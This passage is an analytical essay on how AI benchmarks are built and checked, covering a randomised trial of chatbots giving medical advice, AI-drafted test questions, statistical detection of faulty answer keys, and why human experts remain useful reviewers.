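The best evidence on ordinary users comes from a randomised trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache, and agreed on the best course of action for each. The five options ranged from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions a person should consider.

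The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked them to imagine themselves in one or two of the scenarios. They randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. Each group gave 600 responses.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They chose the right action no more often than the control group, whose odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

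The transcripts show where the information got lost:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

On average, about 26 points were lost between the scenario and the chatbot's replies, and at least 34 more between those replies and the participant's final answer. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions participants then listed, 39% were relevant, so participants were barely better than chance at picking out the good suggestions.

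No set of test questions, whoever writes them, can measure that second loss, because it happens after the system has answered. The first loss is closer to what the claim is about. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's opening message gave only part of the necessary information, though in seven of those the participant added symptoms later. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and one was correctly told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

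Ordinary tests did not predict these results. Models sometimes scored above 80% on related questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, while participants using those models scored below 20% on the same topics. Language models playing patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, much more often than real people did, and their scores on the different scenarios were unrelated to people's.

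The participants were acting and had no real symptoms, and the models date from 2024. Better models might ask more questions and explain themselves more clearly, but nobody seems to have repeated the randomised trial with current models. In a newer study, a Google chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the physicians who watched every chat never had to stop one on the preset safety grounds, though they corrected or added to up to six chats. That is encouraging, but the study covered one hospital and Google's parent company paid for it. It also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients make better decisions with the chatbot than without it.

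### How an expert's omission differs from a patient's

The botanist didn't say which plant was the mother because it was too obvious to mention. Another botanist, or an AI system that knew the field's conventions, could have filled the gap. But a patient with a severe headache may not mention his stiff neck because he doesn't know it matters. The system can't infer this from a convention, so it has to ask.

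*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between a tidy test case and what a patient says the "preformulation gap". Doctors close it by taking a history. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the history matched the one finally accepted in 66 cases. An expert who writes a question in her own field has done most of this work before she starts typing, even if she words the question poorly.

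Experts and the public also want different things from an answer. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues asked both groups to set criteria for answers about nutrition and mathematics teaching (*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, 2026). The experts focused on facts and preventing misconceptions, while the lay users focused on presentation and ease of use. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople gave similarly favourable ratings to every model's answers to patient-style questions. The ChatGPT answers that five physicians considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for the laypeople to understand. These groups are tiny, but the findings fit the trial, in which people struggled to pick out the good suggestions.

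Newcomers do resemble one kind of user, the professional with a question about her own work. A lawyer who asks a chatbot about a client's dismissal probably writes much as she would in a first draft of a benchmark question. Newcomers' questions therefore quite plausibly show how AI systems treat users like her, provided that someone keeps the first drafts.

### Testing reliability on everyday prompts

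Google DeepMind has recently tried a more direct approach. Kelly (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, announced a test of how reliable language models are on 544 everyday prompts, together with a hackathon on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. The name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard exam that tests whether a system can ever answer questions that defeat most people. The new test has nearly the reverse aim, which is to find out whether a system ever fails at something people expect it to get right.

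Repeated runs are important because a single run can't show whether a system always fails on certain prompts or occasionally fails on all of them. A system that scores 98% on 544 prompts has failed about 11 of them. If it fails the same 11 every time, users with other requests are unaffected. If it instead fails every prompt one time in 50, any user could encounter a failure, and someone who makes ten requests a day would encounter one about every five days.

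Plain prompts avoid the distortion caused by selecting questions for difficulty. They may still include details that users would leave out, since a careful writer can state everything in a simple question. A test that gives each prompt once and marks the reply will also miss the kind of trouble that people in the medical trial had with the answers.

### An experiment that could test the claim

There seems to be no published study that compares newcomers' and experienced writers' questions on the same content. Medical schools have compared trained and untrained writers, but with different questions, and they tested students. The triage study kept the content fixed, but a language model wrote the patients' messages. A proper test would combine the two designs:

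1. Specialists choose several hundred facts with well-supported answers, such as the 72 chromosomes. They don't screen them for difficulty.
2. For each fact, a newcomer and an experienced question writer from the same field separately write a question that should have that answer.
3. A reviewer corrects both questions, and the researchers keep the drafts, so each fact now has four wordings and one key.
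4. Another expert reads each wording without seeing the key and lists every answer that would be fair. This is needed because a repair can change the question, as eight of the 60 rewrites did in the triage study.
5. Several AI systems answer each wording ten times, both as a plain chat message and with the usual test instructions.
6. People who don't know who wrote each question mark the replies. They also note whether the system asked for missing information or stated an assumption.

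If newcomers' wording matters, the systems should respond differently to the two drafts. If that difference disappears after review, we can't detect it with published benchmarks, though we could with a collection of drafts. The researchers could also discard every question that an older model answered correctly and see how much this screening changes the results.

The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose that the true difference between the two drafts is $\delta$, and that for a share $q$ of the facts a system gets one draft right and the other wrong. With $n$ facts and one run of each, the standard error of the measured difference is about

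$$\sqrt{\frac{q-\delta^2}{n}}$$

If $q$ is 20% and $\delta$ is five points, 200 facts give a 95% margin of about six points, which is too wide to be useful. With 600 facts, the margin falls to 3.6 points. Repeated runs would also help, because some of the differences between drafts will be due to chance.

None of this would show whether newcomers resemble users. To test that, the researchers would need members of the public to ask about the same facts, which is possible for employment law or a headache but not for lily embryology. They could describe a situation to each person, as the medical trial did, and collect the first message the person would send. Asking people to reword a finished question wouldn't work, because the question would already contain the details they might have left out.

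The systems should also be able to ask for missing information. Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest writing the patient's replies in advance, so that every model that asks gets the same information. In the lily example, a system would still have to guess which plant was the mother unless it asked. If it asked, it would be told that the mother was the diploid, and could then answer 72.

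## What expert reviewers add when AI systems can check questions

People did most of the reviewing described so far. In 2024 there was little alternative, because an AI system that failed a question couldn't be relied on to check the answer key. The best systems of late 2026 are much better able to do this. They outscore the experts on GPQA by more than 20 points. GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 79% and 95% on six physics benchmarks after Ansari and colleagues had dropped or repaired the faulty questions. A test builder could reasonably ask whether she still needs human reviewers.

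What expert reviewers add depends on which job they are doing. Coaching looks easy to hand over to AI systems. Asking a newcomer which lily is the mother takes little knowledge of botany, and an AI system can ask within seconds, while the newcomer is still writing. Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam got instant feedback on difficulty but not on clarity, a gap such a tool would fill. Judging fit mostly means applying written rules, which AI systems can do passably, though the best model in BenchMarker was only modestly better at spotting writing flaws than a rule of never reporting any. Verifying the answer key is harder to hand over, because it depends on what the AI systems know.

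### AI drafts and experts decide

An AI system wrote the first drafts of the questions in IslamicTurathBench, the test of Islamic scholarship. Three professors chose 35 source works, according to *A Multi-Task, Multi-Discipline Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Gaben, Sbahi and colleagues, 2026). A researcher with a master's degree then read the works closely and picked out passages that contained a testable idea. She gave each passage to Gemini 2.5 Pro with instructions on format and difficulty, threw out the unsuitable drafts and edited the Arabic of the rest. The professors checked the edited questions. The paper describes the 3,465 questions as "expert-authored", which overstates the experts' role in writing them, but experts did decide what to ask about.

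The team also used AI systems to look for faults. In a trial run, they flagged 462 questions because GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored badly, two AI markers gave very different marks to the same answer, or a comprehension question didn't match its passage. The experts corrected 112 of these questions and left the other 350 unchanged. Most of the corrections involved wording or reference answers, and only 12 multiple-choice keys were wrong.

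The flags let the experts concentrate on 13% of the questions, but three out of four flags were false alarms. If a team had let an AI system "fix" every flagged question, it would have changed 350 sound ones. The audit also gives no estimate of how many faults remain among the 3,003 unflagged questions.

*MoveBench* (Li, Bian and colleagues, 2026) gave AI systems more of the work. It tests advice on sport and health, and comes from the Chinese fitness company Keep and a sports university in Beijing. Gemini 3.0 Pro generated the questions. An AI reviewer rejected any it rated moderate or high risk, and experts then approved, revised or rejected the rest.

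The finished test has 809 questions, and all 15 AI systems that took it got every single-answer question right. The right answers may have been easy to spot. In a published sample question about whether living on black coffee, juice and milk is a good way to lose weight before wedding photos, the right option is by far the longest and the only one that warns of muscle loss and an irregular heartbeat.

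The order of the checks may have contributed. If an AI reviewer gets a question wrong, it treats the correct answer as an error, and the question never reaches an expert. This process should therefore let through few faulty questions, but also few that AI systems get wrong.

### AI systems as judges of quality

Researchers at Alibaba went further and automated the writing completely. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SPM-Bench*, built 2,703 questions about microscope images from recent research papers. One model wrote the questions and another criticised the drafts. Four models then rated a sample of 200 questions from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including these:

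| Rater | Clarity | Correctness of the answer | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.64 | 4.03 | 3.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.93 | 4.12 | 4.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.92 | 4.72 | 4.18 |
| Qwen 3.6 Max | 4.35 | 4.81 | 4.74 |

I think this is fairly weak evidence that the questions are of near-expert quality, though Xiao and colleagues call it strong. GPT-5.5's average of 4.03 for correctness could come from giving nearly every question a four, indicating slight doubt about the key, or from giving three-quarters of them a five and the rest a one. In the second case, it rated about 50 of the 200 keys as wrong. The raters also differ by almost a point on overall quality, and the highest scores come from Alibaba's own model.

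GPT-5.5 also scored surprisingly low on the test itself, getting 55% of the questions exactly right, compared with 71% for the older GPT-5.2. Xiao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have changed its training priorities. GPT-5.5 was also the harshest rater, so another possibility is that it rejects faulty answer keys that the other models accept. A microscopist could probably check this by reading a few dozen of the questions that GPT-5.5 was marked wrong on.

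### Finding faulty questions from the pattern of answers

It is possible to look for faulty questions without asking an AI system for its opinion of them. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, needed only a record of which systems had got which questions right. They start from the usual practice of summarising a system by its average score. If that score really captures everything the test says about a system, then a single ability must explain the answers, and the chance that system $i$ gets question $j$ right is

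$$P_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-z_j)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the system's ability and $z_j$ is the question's difficulty. This is called the Rasch model. More ability always means a better chance, so systems that get one question right should tend to do well on the others too. Truong and colleagues measure this with three statistics, none of which should be negative:

- The item–total correlation compares the marks on a question with the systems' total scores.
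- The average tetrachoric correlation compares the question with every other question in turn. It treats each right or wrong mark as the visible result of an ability that varies continuously.
- The scalability coefficient adds up how strongly the question's marks vary together with those on all the other questions, and compares the sum with what chance would produce.

A negative value means that weaker systems tend to do better on the question than stronger ones, so a person should look at it.

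Suppose a biologist who had never worked on lilies had written the lily question and recorded 48, the answer from the textbook rule. Six invented systems take a test that includes it, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

| System | Total score | Answer to the lily question | Mark if the key is 48 | Mark if the key is 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 72 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 80 | 72 | 0 | 1 |
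| C | 70 | 48 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 50 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 40 | 48 | 1 | 0 |
| F | 30 | 48 | 1 | 0 |

Writing $x_i$ for the mark and $S_i$ for the total score, with bars for averages, the item–total correlation with the wrong key is

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(S_i-\bar{S})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2\,\sum_i (S_i-\bar{S})^2}}=\frac{-40}{\sqrt{1.5\times 2800}}\approx -0.62$$

The two best systems answer correctly for lilies but are marked wrong, while three others are marked right for applying the wrong rule. Correcting the key to 72 raises the correlation to about +0.82. With six systems, a negative correlation could easily be due to chance. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 systems from at least ten organisations.

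AIR-Bench, a safety test, contains a real case. A prompt full of slang asks for a comic-book character who is a scheming "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur". "Bird" here means a woman, and the test checks whether a system produces a harmful stereotype. Systems that missed the slang and wrote about an actual bird did better.

People inspected the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks. In one benchmark, 42 of the 50 (84%) were faulty, and the share was lower in the others. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the flagged questions included 16 faulty ones that an earlier revision had missed. In a Thai exam, a question about the number of nouns in a passage had no correct option, apparently because a scanner had misread the Thai numeral for seven as a three. A native speaker who reviewed that exam also found questions that depended on Thai cultural norms.

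Truong and colleagues also tried having a model do the first inspection. On 100 GSM8K questions, 98% of o1's flags were right. This is little evidence of how well a model can check experts' answers, though, because the marking was the only fault in about 28 of the roughly 30 faulty questions. For instance, the marking program accepted "$7" but not "$7.00".

A negative correlation doesn't prove that a question is faulty, because a test may measure more than one ability. *BenchMIRT*, an analysis by the American research institute Ai2 of 100 models' results on more than 34,000 questions, found two main abilities, safety and general reasoning. Models that reasoned better tended to score lower on WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge. The test is meant to work this way, since models score higher on it by refusing or failing to provide that knowledge. Someone has to know what a test is for before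 deciding that a strange pattern in its results is a fault.

The method is also useless if every system gets the same mark on a question, as happened with most questions that passed the screening for Humanity's Last Exam.

### Do AI systems make the same mistakes?

The case for doing without human reviewers goes roughly like this:

1. AI systems now answer closed-ended questions more accurately than many experts do.
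2. If several systems from different companies agree on an answer, it is very unlikely that they are all wrong.
3. They can check every question in a benchmark, at a small fraction of what experts cost.
4. So test builders should let AI systems verify the answer keys.

Agreement among AI systems makes error very unlikely only if their mistakes are largely independent. Suppose three systems each get 10% of questions wrong. If their mistakes are independent, all three will be wrong on one question in a thousand. But suppose half of each system's mistakes are on questions that mislead every system, such as those where a textbook rule has a little-known exception. Then all three are wrong on 5% of questions, fifty times as many, and adding ten more systems would hardly lower that percentage.

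Nobody seems to have measured how often the best current systems share mistakes about answer keys, but there are signs that they make similar judgments. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared how AI systems and experts assessed the same research papers on microbes and cancer. The AI systems tended to list the same limitations, while the experts mostly listed different ones. The AI systems and the experts also caught different errors. GPT-5 found three that the human evaluator had missed. A human found four, and among the AI systems only GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash spotted one of them, a miscalculated percentage.

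Repeated answers from a single system are even weaker evidence. In one physics question that Ansari and colleagues kept as sound, GPT-5.6 Sol had to add three numbers. In all four attempts, it correctly found the numbers, 48, 16 and 128, but then added their reciprocals instead. Anyone who took the four matching answers as confirmation would have replaced a correct answer key with a wrong one.

An audit of medical questions in *From Small to Large* (2026) shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model or the answer key is wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 612 questions and then judged their keys. A second AI reviewer tried to defend every key that Claude had flagged, and a flag stood only if this reviewer also rejected the key. The set included 94 questions that all twelve models under test had failed, with at least eight choosing the same answer. Both reviewers rejected the key for 59 of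 these (63%), but for only 13% of the questions on which the four leading models disagreed with each other.

Many of the 59 answer keys may be wrong and the models right, or the two AI reviewers may have shared the models' misconception. Both explanations would produce the same figures, so doctors will have to decide between them. The researchers have released the flagged questions for doctors to review.

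If the systems that a test measures also check its questions, the test can miss mistakes they share. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred AI model, describes an audit in which three leading models reviewed every question that at least one of the selected strong models had failed. *Jais 3* acknowledges that this can't detect faults in questions where all the selected models' answers matched the key. If the key to the lily question is wrongly 48 and every system answers 48, nobody reviews the question. If the key is 72, it looks like a mistake, and an organiser who trusts the systems changes it to 48. In both cases, every system gets the mark for a wrong answer.

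### Human reviewers miss a lot too

Human reviewers also learn from the same textbooks as each other, and they have much less time. The best example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem, but second reviews of a random sample, commissioned by Epoch AI, found errors in about one problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a full human review would follow.

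The final number was higher still, at 42% of the original 350 problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the June update corrected 135 and removed 12. If the earlier sample was typical and both reviews counted the same kinds of error, the second human reviewers had missed about seven faults out of eight. The June update may have included smaller corrections, so the real figure could be lower, but it would have to be much lower to show that the human reviewers did well. Even the first public example contained a formula that made no sense, and apparently nobody had told its author until *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* did.

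Mathematics suits this kind of review unusually well because a mathematician can often confirm a broken step once an AI system has pointed to it. False alarms are more common in subjects that depend on interpretation. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) compared a panel of AI systems with the author's judgement of 500 translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language. The panel caught 185 of the 190 errors the author found, but also flagged 102 translations the author considered valid. Someone who reread only the flagged translations would still have to read 287 of the 500.

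In MoveBench, experts and AI judges applied the same 300 marking criteria to answers. Individual experts matched the final agreed marks on 81% to 86% of the criteria, and individual AI judges on 62% to 76%. The comparison favours the experts, because a senior colleague started from their marks when settling the final ones.

Neither of these compares people with AI systems at checking answer keys, and nobody seems to have published a good comparison. That would require people and AI systems to review the same questions separately, and a trustworthy way to establish who was right.

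For now, the strongest reason to keep a human reviewer is that she makes different mistakes from the AI systems, even if she makes more of them. Suppose the three AI systems are all wrong on the same 5% of questions, and an expert is wrong on 20%. If her mistakes are independent of theirs, all four are wrong on only 1%. Adding a fourth AI system that gets the same misleading questions wrong would leave the figure at 5%. The expert helps in this way only if she answers before seeing the AI systems' answers and knows more about the subject than what is in the textbook they all learned from.

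### What is left to people

AI checks create a good deal of work for people, because many flags require a decision, not just a correction. Of the 60 flags upheld among the medical questions on which the leading models disagreed, only four were for a wrong answer key. Two were for outdated keys, 15 were for questions with another equally defensible answer, and 39 were for questions that were ambiguous or otherwise flawed. Someone has to decide whether to reword such a question, accept two answers or drop it, based on what the test is meant to measure, and that decision shouldn't be left to the systems being tested.

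People also know things that nobody has written down. If a chemist's answer key comes from her own lab work and contradicts the published literature, an AI reviewer would probably flag it as wrong, but another chemist who has used the same procedure might recognize that it is right. Such questions may make up a growing share of those that AI systems can't answer.

The reviewers' last job is to decide what is worth asking. The single-answer questions in MoveBench can't distinguish between current systems, though they may be clear and correct. The models that rated SPM-Bench scored its accuracy, clarity and answer options, but not whether a microscopist would need to know the answers. In IslamicTurathBench, the professors made that kind of decision when they chose the 35 books, before Gemini drafted anything.

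It would be sensible to have AI systems check every question and experts settle the disputed ones. The experts should also answer a random sample of the questions on which all the AI systems agree with the key, because a shared mistake there would otherwise go unnoticed. The medical audit included 60 questions that every model had solved, but another AI system checked them. If a doctor answered those 60 and found no faults, the true rate of faults among such questions could still be as high as 5%. To lower that limit to 1%, she would have to answer about 300 and find no faults.
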